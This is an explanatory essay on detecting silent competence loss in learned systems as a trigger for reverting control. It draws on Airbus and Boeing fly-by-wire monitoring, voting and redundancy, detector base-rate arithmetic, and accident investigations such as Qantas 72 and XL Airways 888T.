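# Detecting when a learned system is out of its depth, as a trigger for handing back control

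## What has to be detected before control can be handed back?

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's stick and send electrical signals to the actuators that move the control surfaces. They can also keep the pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft, but only while they have reliable data. When they lose it, they switch to a simpler set of rules that needs less data and gives less protection. Reversion is this kind of switch, from a capable but suspect controller to a simpler one, a safe stop or a human.

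A learned system gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Neural networks that find pedestrians in camera images and language models that answer questions are both learned systems. Such a system needs a fallback and a trigger for switching to it. The trigger is hard to design because a learned system can give wrong outputs while its hardware and software run normally and nothing signals trouble. We call this silent competence loss.

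### Reversion in an Airbus

Airbus calls these sets of rules control laws. Under the A330's normal law, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, the stick sets a load factor (the lift on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight), and the computers keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and angles within which it can fly safely. They limit bank to 67 degrees and pitch to 30 degrees nose up, and they prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Certain failures trigger alternate law, which has two grades. A fault in one air data reference, a unit that supplies airspeed and altitude, triggers the milder grade, which removes the pitch limit and the automatic stall protection but keeps the limits on bank and load. Faults in two such units trigger the more severe grade, which also removes the bank limit. If all three inertial reference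 units or all three primary flight computers fail, the aircraft drops to direct law, in which the control surfaces simply follow the stick, with no autopilot and no protections.

Nearly every trigger on that list is a broken or missing part. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) mentions one exception. When the computers' inputs lie far outside the maximum certified envelope, only a simple law based on the positions of the sticks and the control surfaces is active. This is the closest an Airbus comes to the trigger that a learned system needs, because it responds to the situation even if nothing has broken. It is feasible because engineers can define the envelope with a handful of measured quantities. Nobody has a comparable list for the camera images on which a pedestrian detector performs well.

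The fallbacks are more familiar. A learned controller can give way to a simpler one that engineers can verify, much as an airliner's normal law gives way to direct law. A car can pull over. A human can take the wheel, or read a scan that a model has left unclassified. A chatbot can make a safe stop easily, by withholding an answer. An airliner has no safe stop in mid-air, so pilots must be able to fly it with any or all of its protections gone.

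### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error.

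Faults cause errors and errors cause failures, but the chain can stop at any point. A fault may lie dormant for years until a particular input activates it. An error may disappear before it does any harm, for instance if the program overwrites the bad value. One component's failure is also a fault for the next component. If ice blocks an airspeed probe, the probe fails, and its failure is an external fault for the computer that reads it.

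Avižienis and colleagues also sort failures by whether the user gets a warning. A failure is signaled if a mechanism inside the system detects the loss of service and gives a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. The mechanism can itself fail, either by giving no warning when service has been lost or by raising a false alarm when it has not.

In this taxonomy, silent competence loss is an unsignaled content failure, meaning that the output arrives on time and in the right format but its content is wrong. The taxonomy uses the term "silent failure" for a different case, in which a system delivers no output at all. An observer who expects output can usually notice its absence.

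The fault is less clear. On the broad definition there has to be one, since something caused the error. If the training data held too few cyclists at night, for example, that is a fault from the development phase, and it lies dormant until a cyclist turns up at night. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) uses the terms this way, counting semantically incorrect text as a failure and noting that poor training data can be the fault behind it.

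The car industry instead uses separate standards for malfunctions and for "functional insufficiencies", meaning shortcomings in the specification or in performance. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from functional insufficiencies. As *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out, a perception module may miss an object on the road without any hardware or software fault, and that hazard falls under ISO 21448. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the two are kept apart because insufficiencies call for different countermeasures than malfunctions do. The same paper objects that this leaves engineers with two sets of paperwork to keep consistent.

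Hardware faults and environmental conditions can also overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside the sensor, which is partly broken hardware and partly weather. Papers also differ in how they use "fault" and "error". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software-engineering standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, which reverses the usage in which a fault causes an error.

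For the design of a trigger, the choice of words probably matters less than the practical difference in what has to be detected. A flight computer can look for the broken part or for its immediate trace, such as two channels (redundant paths that compute the same quantity) that disagree by too much for too long. Looking for the fault is of little use with silent competence loss, because the gap in the training has existed since installation and is also present on the thousands of inputs that the system handles well. Even an engineer who knows all about the gap cannot tell from it whether the present output is wrong. The detector therefore has to find the error on the current input, in time to act.

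*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists anomalous inputs, model uncertainty and unsafe outputs as targets for monitoring. Anomaly and uncertainty are only proxies for error. A model can be right about a strange input and wrong about a familiar one, so a detector that is excellent at spotting strange inputs may still be mediocre at spotting mistakes. A detector's measured performance therefore depends on what its testers counted as a bad case.

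### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector computes a score for each case, with higher scores for more suspect cases, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score might be the case's distance from the training data, a measure of the model's uncertainty, or the difference between two channels.

A yes-or-no alarm can go wrong in two ways. It can stay silent on a bad case, which is a missed detection, or go off on a good case, which is a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that do. The share of alarms that are false is a very different number, as the arithmetic below shows. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so only a better score can improve one without worsening the other.

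Aircraft designers face the same trade-off. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, call for detection settings wide enough to avoid unwanted disconnections, yet tight enough that the aircraft can tolerate whatever goes undetected. The second condition ties the threshold to what the aircraft can withstand rather than to a standard percentage.

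Detection delay is the time between the start of the trouble and the alarm. A detector that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but leaves the fallback less time to work. Many published tests score each input separately and don't measure delay, so an alarm that would have come after a collision can count as a success.

Researchers often compare detectors using a measure that does not depend on any one threshold, usually the AUROC. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. For example, suppose three bad cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four good ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one bad and one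 good case, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

The AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no one would use. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is more concrete. It is the share of good cases that set off the alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of bad cases. In the toy example, catching at least 95% of three bad cases means catching all three. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.4, where one good case in four sets off the alarm. Papers on out-of-distribution detection (spotting inputs unlike the training data) differ in which class they hold at 95%. Under one common convention, the figure is the share of strange inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

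### When errors are rare

None of these figures depends on how often bad cases occur. The value of an alarm depends on it heavily.

Suppose that a model errs on 1 input in 1,000. A detector catches 95% of its errors and falsely rejects 5% of its correct outputs. Over 100,000 inputs the counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Model right | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
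| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, which is under 2%. The detector has not malfunctioned. There are simply so many correct outputs that 5% of them swamps 95% of the errors. Neglecting this is the base-rate fallacy. In general, if *p* is the share of inputs on which the model errs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

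The detector still reduces the number of wrong outputs that go through from 100 in 100,000 to 5. The share of all cases in which the model is wrong and the detector lets the output pass is the residual hazard, *p*(1 − *d*), here 0.005%. The share in which the model is right and the detector rejects the output anyway is the availability cost, (1 − *p*)*f*, here just under 5%. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. About fifty for each real error may be acceptable if each one only prompts a second look by a slower program, but not if each one causes an emergency stop.

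The detector in this example is already very good. If the scores for right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, 95% detection at 5% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%, which on the same assumption requires an AUROC of about 0.9996. The designer could instead raise the threshold and accept more misses. Allowing the 0.99 detector one false alarm per 1,000 correct outputs would cut the false alarms from 4,995 to about 100, but the detector would then catch only 58 of the 100 errors, and most of the alarms would still be false.

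For the same detector, the share of alarms that are real depends on how often the model errs. If it errs on 1 input in 10, about two thirds of the alarms are real. In a test set that is half errors, 95% are. A balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how an alarm will perform in service, though it is a sensible way to compare two scores. The error rate can also change during use. A vision model that is normally reliable may err often in fog, so an alarm in fog is more likely to be real than the same alarm on a clear day, provided that fog does not increase false alarms by as large a factor.

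A camera that takes ten images a second takes 100,000 in under three hours, so the detector in the table would raise a false alarm about once every two seconds. One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row, which adds a few tenths of a second of delay. If false alarms were independent from image to image, the chance of one on each of three given successive images would be 1 in 8,000. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless lorry with an odd paint job stays in view for many images and can set off the alarm on each of them.

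Traverse and colleagues write that Airbus found it difficult to fine-tune all the failure-detection mechanisms, and that a monitor which is too "talkative" can burden the airline. Airbus hears about those false alarms because someone has to deal with each one. The 5 missed errors in the table are harder to find, because in service they sit among 94,910 outputs that raised no alarm. Unless somebody checks a good sample of those outputs against the truth, or an accident reveals one of the errors, the operator can't know the model's real error rate or the share of errors that the detector catches.

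## How do flight computers notice that a channel is wrong?

A flight computer has no independent record of the true airspeed or the correct rudder angle, so it checks a channel against another that should give the same answer. In comparison monitoring, the computer declares a fault if the two differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time. Most fault detection in fly-by-wire airliners works this way, and a few checks on single channels catch some of the faults that comparison misses.

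### Command and monitor pairs

Each Airbus flight control computer has two channels, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and software. The command channel calculates where a control surface should go and drives the actuator, while the monitoring channel makes its own calculation. As Briere and colleagues describe the design, the computer constantly compares certain variables across the two channels, and also compares the surface's actual position with the position the monitoring channel has calculated. If a difference stays above a threshold for long enough, relays cut the computer's outputs. A standby computer then takes over almost instantly, with little or no jerk on the surfaces.

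According to Traverse and colleagues, the first primary computer on the A340-600 normally moves the elevators. If that computer or one of its actuators fails, the second primary computer takes over, using different actuators on different hydraulic circuits. Two secondary computers provide further backup. Any one of the four can control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety target, but Airbus added a fourth so that airlines could take off with one out of order.

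A disagreement within a pair does not show which channel is wrong, so the safe response is to discard both. This makes wrong outputs rarer and shutdowns more common. If each channel has a 0.001 chance of failing during a flight, the pair has about a 0.002 chance of shutting down. But a seriously wrong command persists only if both channels go wrong in much the same way or the monitoring itself has failed. Airbus aircraft can tolerate the extra shutdowns because they carry spare computers.

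Two healthy channels never agree exactly. Their sensors differ slightly, mechanics can rig the controls only to within a tolerance, and the two processors do not run in step. Briere and colleagues require the threshold to allow for all three. The timing difference matters most when a signal is changing fast. To take illustrative numbers, if the rudder command is moving at 30 degrees per second and one channel reads the pedals 20 milliseconds after the other, the two commands will differ by 0.6 degrees even though nothing is broken. *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005) describes a system that, like Airbus's, does not synchronise its channels. It has at least three flight-computer channels and four actuator-control channels, which exchange data asynchronously.

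The persistence time, which is how long a disagreement must last before it counts as a fault, filters out brief differences of this kind. However, a wrong command can act on the control surface until that time has passed. A surface that runs away at 30 degrees per second moves 3 degrees in a tenth of a second. Errors that stay under the threshold or end too soon go undetected, and an error that oscillates may reset the timer on every cycle. Airbus engineers therefore work out how the undetectable errors would affect the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure.

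### Choosing the middle of three

With a third channel, a flight computer can keep operating without discarding all the data, because it can use the middle of the three values. This form of voting is called mid-value selection.

The Boeing 777 applies this to whole computers. FlightGlobal lists three digital primary flight computers and four mainly analogue units that control the actuators. The analogue units also digitise the positions of the pilots' controls and send them to the flight computers over three data buses. Each of the three flight computers has three lanes (parallel computing paths), each using a different make of processor. Engineers call this a triple-triple architecture. The lanes within a computer check one another, and the three computers exchange their calculated surface commands and select the middle one. A computer that produces a wildly wrong command can therefore do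 little damage, even before anything has identified it as faulty.

For example, an aircraft might have three airspeed sensors. Sensors A and B read 249 and 251 knots throughout, while sensor C starts at 250 and drifts upwards by 2 knots per second. The computer uses the middle value and rejects any sensor that stays more than 10 knots from it for 3 seconds.

| Time (s) | A | B | C | Middle value | C's distance from it | Status of C |
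|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 249 | 251 | 250 | 250 | 0 | in use |
| 2 | 249 | 251 | 254 | 251 | 3 | in use |
| 5 | 249 | 251 | 260 | 251 | 9 | in use |
| 6 | 249 | 251 | 262 | 251 | 11 | over the limit, clock running |
| 8 | 249 | 251 | 266 | 251 | 15 | over the limit, clock running |
| 8.5 | 249 | 251 | 267 | 251 | 16 | rejected |

C crosses the limit at 5.5 seconds, and the computer rejects it 3 seconds later. By then the middle value has moved by 1 knot, whereas an average of the three would have climbed to nearly 256 knots. So the voter protects the output before it identifies the bad sensor. If C had jumped straight to 300 knots, the middle value would still have been 251. If that jump had lasted only 2 seconds, the computer would have kept using C. A slow drift takes much longer to catch. At 0.01 knots per second, C would take over 18 minutes to reach the limit.

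Once C is excluded, A and B can still check each other, but a disagreement no longer shows which one is wrong. Airbus's normal laws need at least two independent sources that agree. Briere and colleagues write that the computers fall back to a direct law when repeated failures make comparison impossible.

Voting fails when two sensors drift together. Suppose B drifts upwards at the same rate as C while A stays correct. The middle value follows the drifting pair. After 4.5 seconds A is more than 10 knots below it, and 3 seconds later the computer rejects A, the only sensor that was correct. EASA's *AD 2015-0124R3* (2015), a directive from the European aviation regulator, describes a related hazard on the A330 and A340. If all airspeed sources differ significantly, the aircraft switches to alternate law and the autopilot disconnects. But two of the sources may later become similar "while still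 erroneous", and the computers then restore the flight director bars, which show the pilot where to steer.

Designers also have to decide whether a rejected channel can come back. If the computer latches the fault, it keeps the channel out until a reset, even if the readings agree again. Latching stops an intermittent fault from switching a channel in and out, but it can also keep a healthy channel out for the rest of the flight after a momentary disturbance. *Airborne Advanced Reconfigurable Computer System (ARCS)*, a design study for a transport aircraft, describes a computer that steps down from three channels to two and then to one as faults accumulate, but restores the redundancy if a fault turns out to be transient.

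### Checks without a second channel

Some checks need only one channel's readings and some knowledge of what is possible. A range check rejects a value that a working sensor could not produce, such as an airspeed of 2,000 knots on a subsonic airliner. A rate check rejects an impossible change, such as a jump of 100 knots between two readings a tenth of a second apart. Both checks are quick and work well on broken wires and scrambled data, but neither can catch a wrong value that looks reasonable. An airspeed reading frozen at 250 knots would pass both for as long as the aircraft stayed in the air.

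A more demanding check uses the laws of motion to compare different kinds of sensor. Briere and colleagues call this analytical redundancy, and Airbus uses it when only one inertial unit is left to supply the pitch rate (how fast the nose is rising or falling). The computer estimates the load factor from the pitch rate and compares it with the accelerometer readings. In a steady pull-up, the extra acceleration is the aircraft's speed multiplied by its pitch rate. At 230 metres per second, a pitch rate of 1 degree per second should add about 0.4 to the load factor. If the accelerometers show no change, at least one of the instruments is wrong. The check would miss a small error in the pitch rate, because the resulting difference would fall within the tolerance.

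The computers also monitor their own execution. A watchdog is a timer that a program must keep resetting, so it runs out if the program hangs. It does not detect a program that runs on schedule but calculates the wrong answer.

Other faults stay hidden because the broken part has not yet been needed. A monitoring channel may lose its ability to raise an alarm, and normal operation won't reveal this while the command channel is healthy. Airbus looks for these latent failures with built-in tests. A computer typically tests itself and the equipment connected to it when the aircraft powers up, which happens at least once a day. The chance that a monitor has already failed grows with the time since its last test. With an illustrative failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, this chance is about 0.0001 after 10 hours and 0.01 after 1,000. According to Traverse and colleagues, Airbus also keeps standby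 computers powered, so that dormant faults become active and the system can isolate them before it needs those computers. A built-in test finds only the kinds of fault its designers thought to test for, and a test at the gate can miss a fault that appears only in flight.

### Faults that channels share

The case for redundancy rests on simple arithmetic. Take a system that works as long as two of its three channels work, and suppose that each channel fails with probability *q* = 0.001 over some period. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more channels fail is

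3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ ≈ 0.000003.

That is over 300 times better than a single channel. Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that makes all three fail. These common-mode failures add 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the total. The total is then about 0.000013, and common-mode failures account for more than three quarters of it.

Better components reduce the independent term more than the shared one. If *b* is the shared fraction, the shared term is *bq* and the independent term is roughly 3*q*², so shared failures are more likely when *b* is greater than 3*q*. Making every channel a hundred times more reliable would cut the independent term to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the shared term only to 10⁻⁷. Traverse and colleagues give the regulators' target for catastrophic combinations of failures as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If we read the improved figures as hourly rates, the independent failures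 would meet that target and the shared ones would miss it by a factor of 100. A fourth identical channel would not help, because the shared cause would make it fail too.

The arithmetic also treats all failures alike. Two channels that fail in different ways will disagree, so the system at least detects a fault. If a shared cause produces the same wrong number in every channel, the channels agree and the comparison misses the fault.

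Airbus's main defence is dissimilarity, meaning channels with different designs. On the A320, one company built the elevator and aileron computers around the 68010 microprocessor. Two others cooperated on the spoiler and elevator computers, which use the 80186. The two types have different specifications, and each runs different programs in its command and monitoring channels, so the aircraft carries four software packages, although one could do the job. The designers also put the computers in three separate places and routed the monitoring links apart from the control links, so that local damage is less likely to disable everything.

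Traverse and colleagues report that having two types of computer has helped in service. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both copies of the elevator and aileron computer shut down. The second copy did not help because it got hot too, but the other type of computer was still available.

Dissimilarity is hard to maintain. As the number of electronics suppliers shrinks, two design teams that choose their parts independently are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones, so Airbus now has the teams work together to choose different parts. Within a single computer, the command and monitoring hardware have basically the same design, and only the software differs. Independently written programs can also fail on the same inputs, which matters a great deal for voting among learned models.

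A fault message does not prove that the part it names is broken. In 2022, the European regulator issued an emergency directive after the primary computers on an Airbus A350 indicated that both elevator actuators were faulty, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness' *EASA EAD*. Investigators found incorrect instructions in a new version of those computers.

### When channels receive different data

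Voting relies on every computer receiving the same values. In a Byzantine fault, one unit sends different values to different receivers. The name comes from a puzzle that Leslie Lamport and colleagues published in 1982, in which Byzantine generals around a city have to agree on a plan by messenger while a traitor among them sends conflicting messages. In electronics, a weak signal halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1 can cause the same conflict, because one receiver may read it as 0 and another as 1.

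Suppose two computers each take a majority vote among three sensors on whether the aircraft is on the ground. Sensor A reads "ground" and sensor B reads "air". Sensor C is faulty, and its signal arrives as "ground" at the first computer and as "air" at the second. The first computer's vote therefore gives "ground" and the second's gives "air". Both computers are working correctly, but a monitor that compares them will detect a disagreement and may shut one of them down.

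Before they vote, the computers could exchange the readings they received. This would expose the conflict, but a faulty computer might send different readings to different partners. In general, it takes four computers to tolerate one that is faulty in this way, unless the messages carry signatures that a faulty computer cannot forge. The exchange also uses capacity on the data network.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003) argues that the people who design, build and maintain highly dependable systems still do not understand Byzantine faults well enough. Kevin Driscoll, a Honeywell engineer who co-wrote it, later described an example from the 777 in a mailing-list post, *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021). He wrote that the aircraft's cockpit information system has full protection against Byzantine faults, but its flight control system uses a mechanism similar to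 signed messages, which gives less provable coverage. The flight control system's designers had discovered the problem too late, when the data network no longer had enough spare capacity for a full exchange.

### China Airlines flight 202

Driscoll was replying to a post about an Airbus A330 that landed in rain at Taipei's Songshan airport on 14 June 2020. All three of its primary flight computers shut down within seconds of touchdown. There were 87 people on board, according to ASN, the Flight Safety Foundation's accident database. Taiwan's investigators published a final report in 2021, and AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces the findings.

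The aircraft touched down at a ground speed of 147 knots, and the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help slow it, began to rise. At touchdown, the computers switch lateral control from the flight law to the ground law. At that moment, the command and monitoring channels of the first primary computer were well out of sync, and the pilot was moving the rudder pedals. The two channels' rudder orders differed by more than the threshold, and the computer shut down. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, but their channels were also well out of sync, and they shut down too.

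The aircraft dropped from normal to direct law, and the pilots could still move all the primary control surfaces. But the ground spoilers need at least one working primary computer, the automatic brakes need two, and the thrust reversers need an unlock signal from the first or the third, so all three systems failed at once. The spoilers retracted about four seconds after touchdown. The captain asked twice whether the automatic brakes were on, began braking manually, and then called on the first officer to help. The aircraft stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway. The investigators concluded that a touchdown farther along the runway or a worse runway surface could have led to an overrun, even if the crew had braked fully as soon as they realised the automatic brakes had failed.

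Technicians examined the first computer and found no fault. The fault recorded by its built-in test came from the comparison between channels, not from the hardware. The investigators called it an "undue triggering" of the rudder monitor, in other words a false alarm, and it happened three times in a row.

Handing control to the next computer is a good response if the cause lies inside the first. Here the cause was a combination of conditions that the next computer was also exposed to. Airbus found no other such triple failure at touchdown in 8.7 million flights by A330s and A340s with the electrical rudder. If the three shutdowns had been independent, a joint rate of about one in 8.7 million landings would mean that each computer shut down on roughly one landing in 200, and airlines would almost certainly have noticed. A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain, but this one would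 have to be wrong by a very large factor for independence to be plausible. The aircraft stayed controllable because the secondary computers, which are of a different type, could still run direct law, but the braking functions had no such backup.

*What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine Generals Problem, and Driscoll agrees. The original puzzle involves a faulty participant, but the investigators identified no broken part at Taipei. Daniels says the command and monitoring channels read different input values because they were not synchronised closely enough. A faulty sensor that sent each channel a different value would have had the same effect on the comparison, so the Byzantine label seems reasonable, though it stretches the usual meaning of "fault".

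Whether the remedy removes the cause matters more. Driscoll wrote that he and a colleague had correctly predicted that the report would recommend the kind of fix that makes a recurrence less likely without dealing with the underlying problem. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025) later gave operators of listed A330-941s, a newer version of the aircraft, twelve months from October 2025 to install a new standard of primary flight computer. It cites a triple shutdown at touchdown with the same cause. The directive identifies the new standard by its part designation but does not explain what Airbus changed, so it does not show whether the change meets Driscoll's objection.

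## How has bad sensor data passed as valid?

The monitors at Taipei raised false alarms, but monitors can also accept bad data, which the computers then use with full authority over the controls. Several of the best-documented cases involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the computers push the nose down when the measured angle nears the limit. A falsely high reading can therefore make an aircraft dive when it isn't near a stall, and a falsely low one can leave a stalling aircraft unprotected.

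### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send occasional wrong values. These units supply airspeed, angle of attack and similar data. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched down on its own. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seatbelt up to the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary of its inquiry, reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

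The unit's processor was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another, so the unit sent out other data as angle of attack. It marked this air data as valid, and none of its built-in tests checked for this kind of mix-up, so the comparison in the flight control computers was the only remaining safeguard.

According to the ATSB's full report, each of the A330's primary computers checked the three units' angle-of-attack values against the middle one 25 times a second. If a value differed from the middle one by more than a threshold for more than 1 second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight without warning the crew.

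The computers used a separate process to choose which value to use for controlling the aircraft. For most quantities they took the middle of the three values, but angle of attack was an exception. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the middle value wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change.

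A single bad sensor affects an average more than it affects a middle value, so the algorithm had another safeguard. If the reading from sensor 1 or sensor 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computer ignored both sensors and held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. When the hold ended, the computer took one sample of the current average without limiting its rate of change or comparing it with sensor 3. It then went back to averaging with the rate limit.

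This works for most faults. If a sensor jumps to a wrong value and stays there, the computer rejects the sensor after 1 second, and by 1.2 seconds it is averaging the two good ones. A single brief spike is over by the time the hold ends. But the method can fail when a sensor spikes twice. The first spike starts the hold but ends within a second, so the computer does not reject the sensor. The second is present when the hold ends, and the computer accepts its value. The table follows the ATSB's reconstruction of the first pitch-down, except that the length of the first spike is illustrative.

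| Time since first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computer uses | State of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | averaging |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | holding the last good value |
| 0.5 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | holding |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | taking one unchecked sample |
| 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | falling slowly from 26° | averaging with the rate limit |

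The other two units worked normally throughout, so the middle value would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees.

Two safeguards, averaging and a rate limit, made things worse. The computers' range check would drop the aircraft to alternate law and switch off the automatic stall protection if the angle was below −10 or above +30 degrees. The spike was far outside that range, but averaging it with a good reading brought it down to 26 degrees, which was inside. Once the spike had ended, the rate limit slowed the return to the correct value. In Airbus's simulations, 0.4 seconds of bad data at the end of the hold kept the nose-down commands active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' sticks had no effect on pitch. The elevators moved 10 degrees, 4 from stall protection and 6 from a function that counters a nose-up tendency at high speed.

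Another monitor on the same aircraft had reacted two minutes earlier. One channel of the autopilot's computer used the middle of the three units' values, and the other used the value from a single unit. A disagreement of only 0.1 seconds between the channels was enough to disconnect the autopilot. The persistence time can be this short because a false alarm there does little harm, since the pilots just fly by hand.

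The flight computers detected a discrepancy only after the aircraft had begun to pitch down. Their unsynchronised command and monitoring channels came out of the hold at different moments and briefly calculated different elevator positions. The first computer gave up control of the elevators. The third took over as master, detected a discrepancy of its own and shut down, so the second took over. All three ran the same algorithm on the same data. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the aircraft pitched down again. This time the series of apparent computer faults put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the stall protection and made the second dive milder. Technicians later found no fault in the computers that could explain either event.

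Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure telling crews to switch off the affected unit when certain warnings appeared. In December 2008 the same failure occurred on another Qantas A330, and the crew switched off the air data part of the unit within 28 seconds. There was no upset, but the ATSB also lists a 2006 flight on which the failure lasted half an hour without disturbing the controls. The spikes could do harm only if they were 1.2 seconds apart, and on most occasions they evidently came at other intervals.

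Airbus permanently fixed the problem with new software. According to the ATSB's record of the safety issue (2011), the software still averaged sensors 1 and 2 but no longer used the 1.2-second hold. It also added checks on the consistency of the three values, including a monitor that rejects a unit whose angle of attack oscillates. The old rejection test restarted with each spike, so a unit could produce repeated spikes without being rejected if each lasted less than a second.

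Qantas 72 was the only known case of this flaw in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and on that classification the algorithm met the certification requirement. It would have missed the catastrophic target of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of about 36, though an estimate from one event is very uncertain. The design had been through peer review, a safety assessment, simulation and testing. *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008* recounts that Airbus had already redesigned the algorithm once after finding a problem with the first version. But the ATSB (2011) concluded that the development process did not fully consider frequent spikes from one unit. Testing is very unlikely to find such a rare event by chance, so someone had to think of the pattern first.

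### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

The A330's algorithm would reject the correct sensor if the other two went wrong together and by similar amounts. The ATSB reports that Airbus knew this when it developed the aircraft and judged a simultaneous failure of two air data units, or of related components, to be "extremely improbable".

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two sensors on an A320 did go wrong together. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease, and the crew were checking its systems on a flight from Perpignan in southern France. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 had stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position until the end of the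 flight.

A case study by the pilot James Albright (2016) quotes the bureau's findings. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at cruising altitude. Sensor 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at 3.8 degrees. Both values were normal for cruise, so the readings were still roughly right when the sensors froze. A frozen reading also passes range and rate checks, so the fault could not be detected until the true angle changed.

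The table shows the result a vote on these readings would give as an aircraft slows and its true angle of attack rises. The true angles are illustrative, and sensor 3 reads them correctly.

| True angle (sensor 3) | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Middle value | Sensor 3's distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 4.2° | 3.8° | 4.0° | 0° |
| 8° | 4.2° | 3.8° | 4.2° | 3.8° |
| 12° | 4.2° | 3.8° | 4.2° | 7.8° |
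| 16° | 4.2° | 3.8° | 4.2° | 11.8° |

The last column is the error of the middle value, but the voter attributes it to sensor 3. Using the mean of the three values doesn't help. At a true angle of 16 degrees the mean is 8, which puts sensor 3 8 degrees away and the frozen sensors only about 4. If two sensors agree and the third differs from them by *d*, the mean lies *d*/3 from the pair and 2*d*/3 from the third, so the third always reaches the threshold first, even when it is the correct one.

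The bureau's findings show that sensor 3 was working when the stall warning first sounded, because the warning came at about the right angle. As quoted by Albright, they do not show whether the flight control computers had rejected the sensor by then. Rejecting it may have made no difference to the stall protection. German investigators found that on the closely related A321, the elevator and aileron computers calculate with only sensors 1 and 2 unless one of them has been rejected, and use sensor 3 only for the comparison. If the A320 had the same logic, its computers would have kept using an angle of about 4 degrees whether or not they had rejected sensor 3.

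The crew had decided to demonstrate the protection that the ice had disabled. The captain levelled off at about 3,000 feet, although the Airbus manual calls for at least 10,000 feet for this check, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. He let the speed fall and waited for the computers to intervene, but the angle they were using never rose. The computers also calculated the minimum speeds on his display from the frozen angles, so those speeds fell in proportion to the aircraft's own speed and were no help to him.

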